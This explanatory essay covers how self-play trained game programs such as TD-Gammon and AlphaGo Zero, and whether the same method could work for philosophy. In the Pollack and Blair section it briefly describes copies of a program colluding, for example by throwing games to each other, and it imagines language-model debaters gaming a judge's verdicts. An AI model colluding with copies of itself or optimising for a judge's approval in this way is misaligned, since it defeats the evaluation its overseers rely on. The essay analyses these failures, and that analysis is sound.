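# Why self-play surpassed humans in board games, and which of its conditions philosophy lacks

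## What is self-play, and what would it mean to use it for philosophy?

Self-play is a way of training a computer program on games it plays against copies of itself. It is a form of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and shifts towards the actions that brought more of it. Programs trained wholly or partly this way have matched or surpassed the best human players of backgammon, Go, chess, shogi (a Japanese relative of chess) and poker, and some of them had no human games to copy.

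*A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) counts past versions of a program among the copies it plays against, and most researchers would agree. But the term "self-play" has no accepted definition, according to *Beyond Games* (2023), a review of game-playing methods in other fields. Some authors use it for single-player tasks in which a program tries to beat its own earlier result, and others apply it to methods in which nothing seems to play against anything. In the narrower board-game sense, one program plays both sides of a two-player game that ends in a win or a draw.

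### A game small enough to see through

In noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe), a position is the state of the board and whose turn it is. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each move in each position. *Experiments on the mechanization of game-learning* (Michie, 1963) describes MENACE, a machine made of matchboxes, with one box for each of the 287 essentially different positions that the opening player can face. Each box held coloured beads, each colour stood for a square, and the mix of colours in the boxes was the policy. To get the machine's move, Michie shook the box for the current position, tilted it, and looked at which bead rolled to the front first.

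The terminal outcome is the win, loss, draw or payoff that the rules assign when a game ends, and MENACE learned only from this. After a win, Michie added three beads of the chosen colour to every box the machine had used in that game. After a draw he added one, and after a defeat he took the chosen bead away. He didn't have to work out which moves were good, because good moves turn up more often in won games than in lost ones, so beads of their colours accumulate over enough games.

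MENACE played against a human. Its successor, a program on a Pegasus 2 computer, took both sides and got through about a game a second. When Michie let both sides learn, they were near expert play after a few hundred games, which at that speed is a matter of minutes. (He called the results preliminary, and in other runs, with one side learning against random moves, the learner never became infallible.)

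If a win counts +1, a draw 0 and a loss −1, the two players' scores always add up to zero. Such a game, in which one side's gain is exactly the other's loss, is called zero-sum.

Beads are a crude way to share out credit, because a blunder in a won game earns beads along with everything else. Most of the stronger programs therefore also learn a value function, an estimate of the expected terminal outcome from a position. For noughts and crosses the value function can simply be a table of numbers, seen from Cross's side. Positions where Cross has a line get +1, positions where Nought has one get −1, and full boards without a line get 0. Every other position starts at 0 too, as a guess. The program picks the move that leads to the highest number when it plays Cross and to the lowest when it plays Nought, apart from an occasional random move to try something new. As the game goes along, it nudges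 the number of each position towards the number of the position that followed:

V(s) ← V(s) + α[V(s′) − V(s)]

Here s is the earlier position, s′ the later one, and α a small fraction that sets the speed of learning. If α is 0.1, the value of the position just before the winning move rises from 0 to 0.1 the first time Cross completes a line. The next time the program, playing Nought, could move into that position, it picks another square, because the alternatives are still at 0. If that square also leaves the line open and Nought loses again, the value of the resulting position rises too, and so on until only the blocking move is left, so the program learns to block without being told to. The values spread backwards, from the ends of games towards the opening.

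The last term is search, which means looking ahead through possible moves and replies before choosing one. The shallowest search compares the positions one move away. A deeper search also considers the opponent's best reply and the best answer to it. In noughts and crosses, a computer can search to the end of the game, so it needs no estimates. Backgammon has roughly 10²⁰ positions, so a program has to stop early and rely on its value function. That function has to generalise, because no table could hold an entry for every position.

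### Why not just copy the experts?

The obvious alternative is to learn from expert examples. The programmer collects positions and the moves strong players made in them, then adjusts the program until it predicts those moves. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2020), a textbook on these methods, describes an early case in which Gerald Tesauro trained his backgammon program Neurogammon on 400 games he had played himself. Its successor, TD-Gammon, learned from the results of games it played against itself and reached the level of world-class tournament players.

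Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues point out in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* that expert data is often expensive, unreliable or unavailable, and that even reliable data may cap the performance of a system that learns from it. A system that perfectly imitated a good player would play only as well as that player and make the same mistakes. In self-play, the opponent improves whenever the learner does, so the training keeps up with the learner's ability.

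The same researchers tested this directly. They trained a second network, with the same design as the one in their self-taught program, AlphaGo Zero, to predict expert moves from a database of human games. This network was better at predicting human moves, and early in training it was also the stronger player, but the self-taught program was beating it within the first 24 hours of training. So predicting experts' moves and playing well are different skills, at least in Go. The researchers could tell which program played better because the rules of Go decide who wins, without an expert's judgment. If they had scored both programs by how often they agreed with professionals, the network trained on human games would have scored higher.

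### From checkers to Go

Self-play is nearly as old as computing. In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959), Arthur Samuel described a program that played against itself as two players, Alpha and Beta. Alpha adjusted how it scored positions after every move, while Beta kept its settings fixed during each game and copied Alpha's whenever Alpha won. Michie's matchboxes and their computer version followed within a few years.

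Samuel also wanted an activity with a body of existing knowledge that he could test the learner's progress against. A program that beats its former self may have become good only at that, and playing an outside opponent is the natural way to check. The matches below come from Silver and colleagues and from Plaat.

| Program | Game | Year | Opponent beaten |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD-Gammon | Backgammon | early 1990s | No single opponent; world-class tournament level |
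| AlphaGo | Go | 2015 | Fan Hui, European champion |
| AlphaGo | Go | 2016 | Lee Sedol, winner of 18 international titles, by 4–1 |
| AlphaGo Master | Go | January 2017 | Leading professionals in online games, by 60–0 |
| AlphaGo | Go | May 2017 | Ke Jie, then top-ranked |
| AlphaGo Zero | Go | 2017 | The AlphaGo version that beat Lee Sedol, by 100–0; AlphaGo Master, by 89–11 |

The table includes both programs that learned from human games before self-play and programs that started from random moves. The versions of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui and Lee Sedol learned from human games first and then improved by self-play, and AlphaGo Master also used human data. AlphaGo Zero started from random moves, and AlphaZero extended its method to chess and shogi. Self-play also took programs past human experts in poker, where players cannot see each other's cards.

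### What these games have in common

Board games became the favourite testing ground for practical reasons that have little to do with how hard they are. *Temporal difference learning and TD-Gammon* points out that a programmer can easily simulate the board, the legal moves, the end of the game and the outcome. Samuel had asked for much the same in 1959 when he called for a definite goal and definite, known rules. Two more features, which people rarely mention because board games have them so reliably, bring the number of conditions to five.

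1. The rules are fixed. The legal moves and their effects are settled before play, and play leaves them unchanged. Samuel remarked that many problems of economic importance have no such rules. He thought a program might in principle work out the rules as part of its learning, but he was happy to leave that complication for later.

2. Simulation is cheap. A simulator is a program that applies the rules and so produces the next position for any move. Self-play eats games: AlphaGo Zero got through 4.9 million of them in a training run of about three days. If each game had needed an afternoon of somebody's attention, there would have been no AlphaGo Zero.

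3. The outcome is self-scoring, meaning that a rule computes it from the final position, with no one's opinion needed. Three crosses in a row are three crosses in a row, whoever is looking.

4. Every game ends. Noughts and crosses is over after nine moves at most. Checkers can drag on, and when Samuel's program stopped a game early it had to judge which side was ahead. That is a weaker kind of result, because it rests on an estimate of the position where a finished game would have supplied a fact.

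5. The players' interests are opposed, as they are in any zero-sum game between two players. Suppose the rules of noughts and crosses paid both sides whenever Cross completed a line. Two copies of a program would soon learn to let Cross finish in three moves. Their scores would be perfect and neither would ever learn to block.

All five conditions were present when self-play worked, but that doesn't prove they are all needed. Some may be unnecessary, or an engineer may be able to build substitutes for them. To find out, we have to look at cases where someone removed a condition.

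### Why ask about philosophy?

Philosophers still disagree on many central questions, though the extent of the disagreement is somewhat controversial. A good number of them find this lack of agreement embarrassing.

Disagreement among philosophers is also a practical problem for anyone who wants to train a program on expert examples. For instance, a program that learns to predict what philosophers write about whether one may kill one person to save five will learn several incompatible answers and roughly how common each one is. The programmer could treat one school's answers as correct, but that choice would settle the question before training starts. DeepMind (2017), the company behind AlphaGo Zero, said it wanted programs that learn without human knowledge because for some problems that knowledge is too expensive, too unreliable or unavailable. Philosophy looks like a candidate for this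 approach, since a program that improves without expert labels would be most useful where experts cannot agree on them.

In an interview with Forethought, a research organisation, the computer engineer Wei Dai discussed whether the philosophical competence of the most advanced AI systems will inevitably lag dangerously behind their abilities in coding, mathematics and science. If self-play worked for philosophy, it would be one way to close such a gap.

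Philosophy looks a bit like a game. In *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy*, Dai compares its visible side to a game of debate, though one that is endless in both time and number of rounds. We can extend the comparison to self-play by having two copies of a language model argue for and against a thesis. The position would be the transcript so far, and a move would be the next argument. The policy would give the probability of each possible next argument. Search would mean thinking through the likely objections before speaking. The value function would estimate the debate's outcome from the transcript.

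In noughts and crosses, the value function can estimate who will win because three in a row wins the game. A philosophical debate would need some counterpart to that rule, and it is not obvious what that would be. *Boundless Socratic Learning* (2024), a paper on systems that improve themselves, describes self-play as a stream of experience that comes with an answer to the question "who won?". Without that feedback, the process is "merely one of self-modification", meaning that the program still changes, but in no particular direction.

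In self-play, a wrong rule for deciding who won may be worse than no rule. Samuel told his checkers program that it is good to have more pieces than the opponent. If he had reversed that one sign, he noted, the program would have tried to give its pieces away and become better and better at doing so. Its learning procedure would still have worked perfectly. Samuel concluded that the experimenter has to set the sign, because it is part of what defines the task. Anyone who sets two copies of a model to argue about free will must likewise decide what counts as winning. They could reward the copy that leaves the other without a reply, or the copy that convinces an audience. They would presumably get a program that is better at silencing opponents or at convincing audiences, but not necessarily better at philosophy.

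Some part of philosophy may have a result that a rule can compute. If not, a judge, either a person or a model, could decide who won. Would training on the judge's verdicts make a program better at philosophy, or only better at getting favorable verdicts?

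## How did TD-Gammon learn backgammon from results alone?

TD-Gammon was the first program to come close to the best human players of a major game mainly by playing against itself. Gerald Tesauro wrote it at IBM in the early 1990s. His main aim was to test whether a certain learning rule could handle a hard problem, not to win at backgammon.

In backgammon, two players race fifteen checkers each in opposite directions along a track of 24 points, moving by the roll of two dice. The first player to take all fifteen off the end of the track wins. A checker alone on a point is a blot, and an opponent who lands on it sends it back to the start. Two or more checkers on a point keep the opponent from landing there, so several such points in a row form a wall. If the loser hasn't taken any checkers off, the win is a gammon and counts double.

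Backgammon has 21 different dice rolls and about 20 legal ways to play each, so every turn multiplies the number of possible continuations by roughly 400, compared with 30 to 40 in chess. Computers of the time couldn't search far ahead, so how well TD-Gammon played depended almost entirely on its value function.

### How a win travels backwards

TD-Gammon's value function was a neural network, a formula with thousands of adjustable numbers called weights. A description of the board goes in at one end. In the middle sit the hidden units, each of which adds up the inputs using its own weights and squashes the total into the range from 0 to 1. An estimate of White's chance of winning comes out at the other end. (The full program had four outputs, one for each side's chance of a plain win and of a gammon, but the arithmetic is the same for each.)

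TD-Gammon chose moves for both sides much as the noughts-and-crosses program did, by scoring every position the roll allowed. Its weights started out random, so its early play was random too.

After every move the program changed its weights by a rule known as TD(λ). "TD" stands for temporal difference, the difference between one estimate and the next:

wₜ₊₁ − wₜ = α (Yₜ₊₁ − Yₜ) Σ λᵗ⁻ᵏ ∇Yₖ, where the sum runs over k = 1, 2, …, t

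Here t counts the moves and w is the list of weights, so the left side is the change in the weights at move t. Yₜ is the network's estimate for the position at move t, and α is the learning rate, a small number as before. If the new position looks better for White than the old one did, the bracket is positive, which suggests that the old estimate was too low. The gradient, ∇Yₖ, lists for each weight how much the estimate for position k would rise if that weight rose a little. Adding a small multiple of the gradient to the weights therefore raises that estimate, and subtracting one lowers it.

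The sum applies the correction to earlier positions as well, using a weight λ between 0 and 1. The latest position gets the full correction, the one before it gets λ times as much, the one before that λ², and so on back to the start of the game. If λ is 0, only the latest estimate changes, and if λ is 1, every position in the game gets the full correction. In *Practical Issues in Temporal Difference Learning*, Tesauro settled on α = 0.1 and λ = 0.7 after some tuning.

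When the game ends there is no next estimate, so the program uses the outcome z instead, which is 1 if White has won and 0 if Black has. The bracket becomes z − Yₜ. This is the only step that uses the game's result, since every other step compares one of the program's own estimates with the next.

A small example shows how correcting guesses with other guesses can bring them close to the truth. Instead of a network, it uses a separate number for each position, as one might for noughts and crosses. Three positions follow one another at the end of a game, all valued at 0.5, with α = 0.1 and λ = 0.

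White wins. Between the three positions there is no difference to learn from, since all of them stand at 0.5. But the last one moves towards the result:

0.5 + 0.1 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.55

In the next game the same three positions come up again. Now the middle one leads to a position worth 0.55, so it moves as well:

0.5 + 0.1 × (0.55 − 0.5) = 0.505

In a third game the estimate for the earliest position would finally change, to 0.5005. The result does affect earlier positions, but slowly, and its effect shrinks with each step back. With λ = 0.7, the first win would have raised all three estimates at once, to 0.5245, 0.535 and 0.55.

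A good position can still lose because of the dice. If an unlucky roll makes White lose the second game, the value of the last position drops from 0.55 to 0.495, which erases the gain from the first game. Over many games the luck averages out. If White wins six games in ten from that position, its value moves towards 0.6 and then fluctuates around it.

Backgammon has far too many positions for a table that stores a separate estimate for each one. A neural network uses the same weights to evaluate every position, so correcting one estimate also shifts the estimates for similar positions, including ones that have never come up.

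### How good did it get?

Tesauro didn't expect much from starting with random play. Two random players can take hundreds or even thousands of moves to finish a game that competent players finish in 50 or 60. He called the approach naive and meant it as a baseline for judging more sensible ones.

Within a few thousand games, the network learned to hit blots, avoid leaving blots of its own and build points, as *Temporal difference learning and TD-Gammon* describes. Subtler ideas appeared after some tens of thousands of games. The best network that saw only the raw board, meaning the number of checkers on each point, had 40 hidden units and trained on 200,000 games, which took two weeks on an IBM workstation. (*Applications and Case Studies*, a textbook chapter on reinforcement learning, gives 300,000 games, but Tesauro's own papers give 200,000.) This network played about as well as Neurogammon,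 which Tesauro had trained on expert games and which had won the backgammon event at the 1989 Computer Olympiad. Each won half of the 10,000 test games between them.

Tesauro had also given Neurogammon hand-made features that the raw network lacked, which are extra inputs describing things experts care about. For a cleaner comparison, he used more than 15,000 positions from expert play to train networks that were given only the raw board. The best self-taught network beat the best of these by 55% to 45% over 10,000 games. Boyan's 1992 Cambridge master's thesis, *Modular Neural Networks for Learning Context-Dependent Game Strategies*, independently replicated Tesauro's self-play result.

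Tesauro offered a plausible explanation for why the network trained to imitate experts played worse than the self-taught one. Experts tend to build blockades and wait. The imitating network learned this style, which led to complicated positions that it couldn't play well. The self-taught network tended to run and hit instead, which was less like expert play, but it had practised the positions that this style produced.

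Tesauro then added Neurogammon's hand-made features to the self-taught network to create TD-Gammon 1.0. It and its successors played sessions against some of the world's strongest players, including the former world champions Bill Robertie and Paul Magriel. The scores below are in points, so gammons and raised stakes count for more than plain wins. The training figures come from *Applications and Case Studies*.

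| Version | Training games | Opponents | TD-Gammon's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 300,000 | Robertie, Magriel and Malcolm Davis | −13 points in 51 games |
| 2.0 | 800,000 | Several top players at the 1992 World Cup | −7 points in 38 games |
| 2.1 | 1,500,000 | Robertie | −1 point in 40 games |
| 3.0 | 1,500,000 | Kazaros | +6 points in 20 games |

Version 2.1 was near parity with the best humans. Robertie trailed it throughout their 40-game session until the last game, which put him ahead by one point. We shouldn't read much into that margin, because luck alone would typically swing a session of that length by about six points in either direction, even if every game were worth just one point. We also shouldn't read much into the six points that version 3.0 won in 20 games.

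The opinions of players who studied its games are better evidence. Robertie estimated that version 2.1 was within a few hundredths of a point per game of the best humans, and thought it would be the favourite in a long session because it never gets tired. Kit Woolsey, who ranked among the top players and had analysed dozens of its games, said it judged positions far better than he did. He said he was still better at small technical matters, such as the endgame.

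The later versions used some human knowledge, with extra inputs for features such as the strength of a blockade and the chance of being hit. Versions from 2.0 onwards also considered the opponent's possible replies when choosing a move but, unlike AlphaGo Zero, did not learn from this search. Players can also offer to double the stakes during a game. Tesauro did not include doubling in the training, and instead fed the network's estimates into a doubling formula from the 1970s.

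Against Gammontool, a commercial program from Sun Microsystems, the best raw network won 66% of its games and the best network with hand-made features won 73%. Some of the gain may have come from the second network having twice as many hidden units and training for 100,000 more games. Even the raw board description contained a little help, because one of its inputs switches on when a single checker stands on a point (a blot) and another when two or more do (a safe point).

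But the features only determined which aspects of a position the network considered. Tesauro didn't specify how much a blockade is worth or when to give one up, so the network had to learn that from the results.

### Why backgammon suited the method

Checkers and Go could also be simulated from their rules and scored automatically, but self-play had achieved much less in those games by the time of TD-Gammon. Tesauro thought backgammon had other properties that helped.

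The dice force exploration. A program that plays itself at a game without dice may keep playing nearly the same game. It can then settle on a very poor strategy that works well against itself in the narrow range of positions it sees. Researchers had already run into this problem in checkers and Go. In backgammon, the rolls take the program into new positions, whether or not it would have chosen them.

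An untrained program that learns only from results has to finish games by chance before it can learn anything. In backgammon, games end even when both sides play at random, because checkers move only forwards unless the opponent hits them, and eventually one side takes all of its checkers off the board. In a game without dice, two random players might move back and forth forever, and the program would never receive a result to learn from.

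Backgammon's value function is smooth, meaning that moving one checker by one point usually changes the chance of winning only slightly. A neural network can approximate such a function fairly easily. In chess, a position is in theory a win, a loss or a draw, and having one pawn on a different square can turn a win into a loss.

Finally, the network could learn simple, useful ideas first. "Blots are bad" and "points are good" are linear concepts, meaning a program can give each feature a fixed value and add the values up. The network learned these within the first few thousand games, and they were enough to play better than a typical human beginner. Later it learned that a feature's value depends on the rest of the board. Holding the 7 point, for instance, helps while a player still has checkers to bring home past it, but hurts once all the other checkers are home. *Temporal difference learning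 and TD-Gammon* suggests that chess and Go would not offer such an easy start, because the value of a piece there depends too much on the pieces around it.

TD-Gammon could also choose good moves when its estimates were inaccurate. The network's estimates were often wrong by a tenth of a point or more, while the difference between a master's move and a mediocre one is usually much smaller. But the positions it compared on any one turn came from the same board and the same roll, so they were nearly identical, and so were its errors about them. If two moves are really worth 0.30 and 0.28 and the network rates them 0.42 and 0.40, it still picks the better move.

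### Would a cruder learner have managed it?

In *Why did TD-Gammon Work?*, Pollack and Blair argued that the learning rule, TD(λ), was "non-essential" to the program's success, which they attributed to self-play and to backgammon itself. They tested this by replacing TD(λ) with about the simplest learning rule available.

This was hill-climbing, which means making random changes and keeping those that seem to help. Pollack and Blair (1998), in *Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy*, give the full account. Their network was much like Tesauro's, with 20 hidden units and 3,980 weights, and it started as a "champion" with every weight at zero. Training then repeated these steps:

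1. Add a little random noise to all the weights of the champion to make a challenger.
2. Let the two play a few games in pairs, with the sides swapped and the same dice for both games of a pair.
3. If the challenger wins clearly enough (three games out of four at first, and later seven out of eight), move the champion's weights 5% of the way towards the challenger's.

The step is only 5% because a bad challenger can win a short match by luck. Pollack and Blair called this the Buster Douglas effect, after a boxer who held the world heavyweight title for nine months.

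Hill-climbing uses only the number of games each side won, without comparing successive estimates or dividing credit among moves. After 100,000 generations, the champion won 40% of its games against PUBEVAL, a moderately good program that Tesauro had trained on the preferences of human experts. The best player in these experiments won about 45%. The result could be repeated with some care. With the original settings, only one of ten new runs produced a competitive player. Raising the standard for challengers only after they had begun to win often enough produced a competitive player in all ten runs.

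Pollack and Blair also tried replacing self-play with a fixed opponent. The champion and the challenger each played the same frozen network from an earlier run, and the challenger had to do better against it than the champion did. They improved quickly at first against a weak opponent but then learned little more, and they improved very slowly against a strong one because they lost nearly every game at the beginning. Every fixed opponent produced a worse final player than using the current champion as the opponent. Self-play keeps the chance of winning near one half, where a result carries the most information.

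They thought backgammon also helped because its games stay undecided for so long. As long as the two sides' checkers still have to pass each other, the chance of winning mostly stays between about 15% and 85%, so almost any move can still matter. Monopoly also has dice, but an early lead in property tends to grow until the trailing player's moves make no difference.

Pollack and Blair explain why self-play so often gets stuck by describing it as a game between a teacher, who tries to expose the student's mistakes, and a student, who tries to avoid being exposed. In self-play the same program takes both parts, and it can find ways to satisfy both at once. Two copies of a chess program might learn to steer every game into a safe draw or, if the rules forbid draws, to take turns throwing games to each other. Neither copy would gain by changing its own behaviour alone, so learning stops at this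 equilibrium, which they call a mediocre stable state. The program no longer exposes its own mistakes, and within self-play this looks the same as having none.

Pollack and Blair found a human example of this in schools, where a student gets all the answers right and rewards the teacher with a good evaluation for not asking harder questions. Two copies of a language model arguing about free will could easily do the same by repeating a few familiar objections that both know how to answer. Pollack and Blair suspect that the dice in backgammon prevent such arrangements, but they didn't test this hypothesis by removing the dice. Far stronger programs in games without dice have since turned out to have blind spots.

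TD(λ) still seems to have mattered. Pollack and Blair believed that their players were about as strong as Tesauro's early networks, but neither side had measured those networks against PUBEVAL. Tesauro did so in *Comments on "Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy"* (1998), where his networks with 10, 20 and 40 hidden units won 50.7%, 55.7% and 60.2% of their games. The network with 20 hidden units is the fair comparison because its design was almost the same as that of the hill-climber, which won 40 to 45%. Tesauro estimated the gap between them at roughly 400 to 550 points on the rating scale for human tournaments, which is about the difference between an average player and a world-class one.

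PUBEVAL is a linear program, which adds up fixed values for features of the board. Tesauro thought that a network that couldn't equal it had probably learned nothing beyond "blots are bad" and "points are good". When he repeated the experiment, he won at most 41% of games against PUBEVAL, and the weights were still so small when progress stopped that the hidden units could only behave linearly.

On the question of strength Tesauro is clearly right, and the claim that his method was inessential goes too far. With hill-climbing, self-play made a passable player. It took a better learning rule to get the part of backgammon that depends on context, and the hand-made features and search came on top of that. (Hill-climbing's ceiling doesn't seem to apply to every method that works by mutation and selection. *GP-Gammon* (2005), which bred backgammon programs by genetic programming, reports one that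 won 58% of 1,000 games against PUBEVAL.)

A more modest version of Pollack and Blair's claim still holds. Random changes to nearly 4,000 numbers turned a completely ignorant player into one that wins 40% of its games against a decent program, when such changes ought to have got nowhere. The fixed rules, the clear result and games that take little compute must have contributed much to this improvement, because hill-climbing has so little else to go on. If anything, it depends on the result more than TD(λ) does. The experiment changed the learner but kept all five conditions from the first section, so it doesn't show what would happen without them.

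### Settling an argument by playing it out

When two backgammon experts disagree about a move, they can do a rollout. They set up the position after each candidate move, have a computer play both sides to the end several thousand times with different dice rolls, and average the results. They treat the move with the higher average as better, and use the difference to judge how serious a mistake the other move would be.

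A rollout needs thousands of games because the differences between moves are small. If each game is worth one point either way, the average of 100 games will typically be off by about a tenth of a point, which could hide the difference between the moves in most expert disagreements. With 10,000 games the error shrinks to about a hundredth. In the early 1990s a single rollout took several hours of computing.

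The most famous dispute that rollouts decided was over how to play an opening roll of 2-1, 4-1 or 5-1. For about thirty years, nearly every expert used the 1 to "slot", which means moving a checker from the 6 point to the 5 point and leaving it there alone. If the opponent missed it, the player could quickly build a strong position, but a hit sent the checker all the way back. The alternative was to "split" the two checkers at the far end of the board by moving one from the 24 point to the 23 point.

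In 1992 Robertie published an article on TD-Gammon that included its rollout of the two plays, in which splitting came out ahead. A few top players tried splitting and did well in tournaments, and others followed. By 1995, according to *Temporal difference learning and TD-Gammon*, splitting had almost entirely replaced slotting in tournament play.

TD-Gammon played both sides in the rollout, so if it played slotted positions badly, the results would make slotting look worse than it is. Experts still had some reason to trust rollouts. They had used a much weaker program for rollouts for years, and its results had been reliable in most normal positions, probably because both sides make similar mistakes that partly cancel out. They trusted it less for decisions about doubling the stakes. The tournament successes were a separate check, since humans played both sides in those games.

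In the final of the 1988 World Cup, Joe Sylvester, then the highest-rated player in the world, rolled 4-4 and made a play that looked obvious. Three world-class commentators, including Robertie, approved of it. TD-Gammon later rated a different play higher, one that used half of the roll to advance two checkers from the back of the board. Hardly any good player would have considered it. TD-Gammon's rollout put that play ahead by nearly a tenth of a point, a large margin by expert standards, and most experts accepted the result.

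Sylvester and the commentators all agreed, and they were probably all wrong. Players discovered this by counting how games ended in rollouts of the two plays, not through a better argument. They worked out the reason only afterwards, concluding that the point those two checkers would have reached was a better defensive post than most people had realised. Philosophers also rely on judgments about cases that nearly everyone shares, and some of those may be as mistaken as the preference for slotting was. To find out which ones, they would need a way to test those judgments, as rollouts test backgammon plays.

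## How did AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero turn the rules into a teacher?

Go is harder to learn by self-play than backgammon because it has no dice to push a program into new positions, and because a single stone can decide whether a large group survives. Two earlier programs that learned Go from self-play, NeuroGo and RLGO, reached only a weak amateur level, according to Silver and colleagues. AlphaGo Zero became much stronger because it searched ahead before every move of its training games and learned from what the search found.

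In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the 361 intersections of a 19 × 19 grid. Stones that the opponent completely surrounds come off the board. The game ends when both players pass, and whoever controls more of the board wins. White gets a few extra points for moving second.

### One training cycle

AlphaGo Zero uses a single neural network with two outputs:

(p, v) = f(s)

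The input s contains the stones on the board now, the stones in the seven previous positions (because the rules forbid repeating a position), and whose turn it is. The first output, p, is the network's policy, a list of 362 probabilities, one for each point and one for passing. The second, v, is its value function, which ranges from −1 if the player to move seems certain to lose to +1 if that player seems certain to win. The weights start random, so both outputs are useless at first.

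Before each move, the program runs 1,600 simulations using a method called Monte Carlo tree search. The tree starts from the current position and branches into the moves tried so far. Each simulation walks down the tree, and at every position it takes the move a with the highest total of

Q(s, a) + k × P(s, a) × √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a))

P(s, a) is the probability the network gave to move a in position s. N(s, a) is the number of earlier simulations that took that move, N(s) is the total for all moves from that position, and k is a constant. Q(s, a) is the average value of the positions those simulations reached, from the point of view of the player choosing the move. So the first term favours moves that have turned out well, while the second favours moves that the network rates highly but the search has rarely tried.

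The walk eventually reaches a position that isn't in the tree yet. The network evaluates it once, and the search adds it to the tree and includes its value in the average for each move that led there.

Suppose there are only two legal moves. The network gives A a probability of 0.8 and B a probability of 0.2, and k is 1. After 16 simulations, A has 12 visits and an average value of 0.1, because the opponent turned out to have a good reply. B has 4 visits and an average of 0.3. The totals are

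A: 0.1 + 0.8 × 4 / 13 ≈ 0.35
B: 0.3 + 0.2 × 4 / 5 = 0.46

so the next simulation tries B. If the averages stay where they are, then after 1,600 simulations A will have about 155 visits and B about 1,445. The network preferred A by 80% to 20%, and the search prefers B by roughly 90% to 10%.

These shares of the visits are the search probabilities, π. For the first 30 moves of a training game, the program picks each move at random according to these probabilities, and after that it plays the most visited move. It also mixes random noise, with a weight of one quarter, into the network's probabilities for the current position, so that the search may try any legal move. This noise helps the program explore, as dice do in backgammon.

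The program plays both sides in this way until the game ends, and the rules determine the winner. Every position from the game gets a label z, which is +1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 otherwise. To save time, the program resigns games that look lost. The result of a resigned game depends on the program's own estimate, so Silver and colleagues turned off resignation in a tenth of the games and used these to keep mistaken resignations below 5%.

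Finally, training adjusts the network's weights, written θ, to reduce this loss:

l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term is the squared difference between the actual result and the network's estimate. If the network estimated 0.1, the term is 0.9² = 0.81 if the player won and 1.1² = 1.21 if the player lost.

The second term measures how far the network's probabilities are from those of the search. It is the sum, over all moves, of the search's probability times the logarithm of the network's probability, with the sign reversed. In the example with two moves, this gives −(0.1 × log 0.8 + 0.9 × log 0.2) ≈ 1.47. If the network, like the search, had given A 10% and B 90%, the term would be about 0.33, the lowest value possible for that search result.

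The last term is the sum of the squares of all the weights, multiplied by c, which was 0.0001. It keeps the weights small, which makes the network less likely to memorise its training positions.

After every 1,000 steps of training, the new network played 400 games against the best network so far. If it won more than 55% of them, it replaced that network and generated the next 25,000 self-play games. Samuel's Beta and Pollack and Blair's backgammon champion also changed after a challenger won, but AlphaGo Zero's challenger came from training on search results, not from random changes.

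### Where the rules come in

Silver and colleagues list what someone would have to replace to teach the program a different game. Apart from the board's shape and symmetries, the list contains only the rules, which determine the legal moves, the position after each move, when the game ends and who wins (under a version of Go scoring that suits a computer). The program gets no hints about good shapes, and it may even fill in its own safe territory, which earlier Go programs ruled out.

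The rules do this work inside the search as well as in the game itself. Each step down the tree needs the rules to produce the next position. When a simulation reaches a finished game, the rules score it, and the network's opinion of that position no longer matters. (MuZero, a later program, learned a substitute for the simulator inside its search.)

If the 4.9 million games of AlphaGo Zero's three-day training run lasted 200 moves each, that makes

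4,900,000 × 200 × 1,600 ≈ 1.6 trillion simulations,

or about six million every second. Training used 700,000 batches of 2,048 positions each, which is 1.4 billion positions. The games themselves contained about a billion, so the average position came up once or twice.

Each AlphaGo Zero game produced only one result but a new set of search probabilities at every move. TD-Gammon had to assign credit to individual moves from wins and losses alone, whereas AlphaGo Zero also had a recommended correction to its policy for each of the 200 positions in a game.

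### How can the search be better than the network that guides it?

The search relies on the network's guesses, and the network then learns from the search. The information that improves those guesses comes from the rules of the game, and returning to noughts and crosses shows how.

Suppose an untrained network gives every empty square the same probability, and Cross can complete a line. Eventually a simulation tries the winning square. This ends the game, so the rules give a score of +1, as they do on every later visit. Most visits soon go to that square, and the network learns to propose the winning move in similar positions.

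One move earlier, on Nought's turn, the improved network steers any simulation in which Nought fails to block towards Cross's win, so the search recommends blocking and the network learns to block too. Each round of training makes the next search effectively deeper, because the network has already learned from the results of earlier searches. All of this learning is ultimately based on finished lines of play, scored according to the rules.

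This rests on a theorem. *Towards Optimal Policy Improvement* (Oren, Vadocz and colleagues, 2026) defines a policy improvement operator as a procedure that takes a policy and returns one that does at least as well from every position and better from at least one, unless the original was already optimal. The simplest such procedure evaluates each move by assuming the old policy makes all the later moves, then picks the best one.

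The proof replaces the old policy's choices one move at a time. If the new policy chooses the first move and the old policy plays the rest of the game, the expected result is, by construction, no worse than if the old policy had played throughout. Letting the new policy choose the second move too again does no worse, and the same holds for each later move. Once the new policy makes every move, its expected result is therefore at least as good as the old policy's.

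The argument assumes a fixed opponent, but in self-play the opponent changes too. Silver and colleagues note that methods of this type extend naturally to games where two players take turns. A bigger gap is that the theorem needs exact values, and AlphaGo Zero only has estimates. *Particle Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) points out that with estimated values, a policy can score better in the search without being better. According to *Evaluating Game Difficulty in Tetris Block Puzzle* (2026), this kind of search also doesn't guarantee an improvement with few simulations, a weakness that a later version, Gumbel AlphaZero, was meant to fix.

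The theorem explains why search could help, but we need measurements to know that it did. Throughout training, the network learned from the moves chosen by the search. Silver and colleagues compared the network's play with and without search using Elo ratings, a scale on which a lead of 200 points means winning about 75% of games. After the longest training run, the network with search was rated 5,185. The same network without search, playing its most probable move, was rated 3,055.

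Even without looking any moves ahead, AlphaGo Zero's network played nearly as well as AlphaGo Fan, the version that beat the European champion. AlphaGo Fan had an Elo rating of 3,144 and used search, running on 176 graphics processors.

Monte Carlo tree search also helps because it averages evaluations over many positions, so errors partly cancel out. Traditional chess programs instead assume the best play by both sides and pass a single value up the tree, so one badly overrated position can determine the choice of move. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) argue in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* that averaging therefore works better with a neural network, whose mistakes can be large and erratic.

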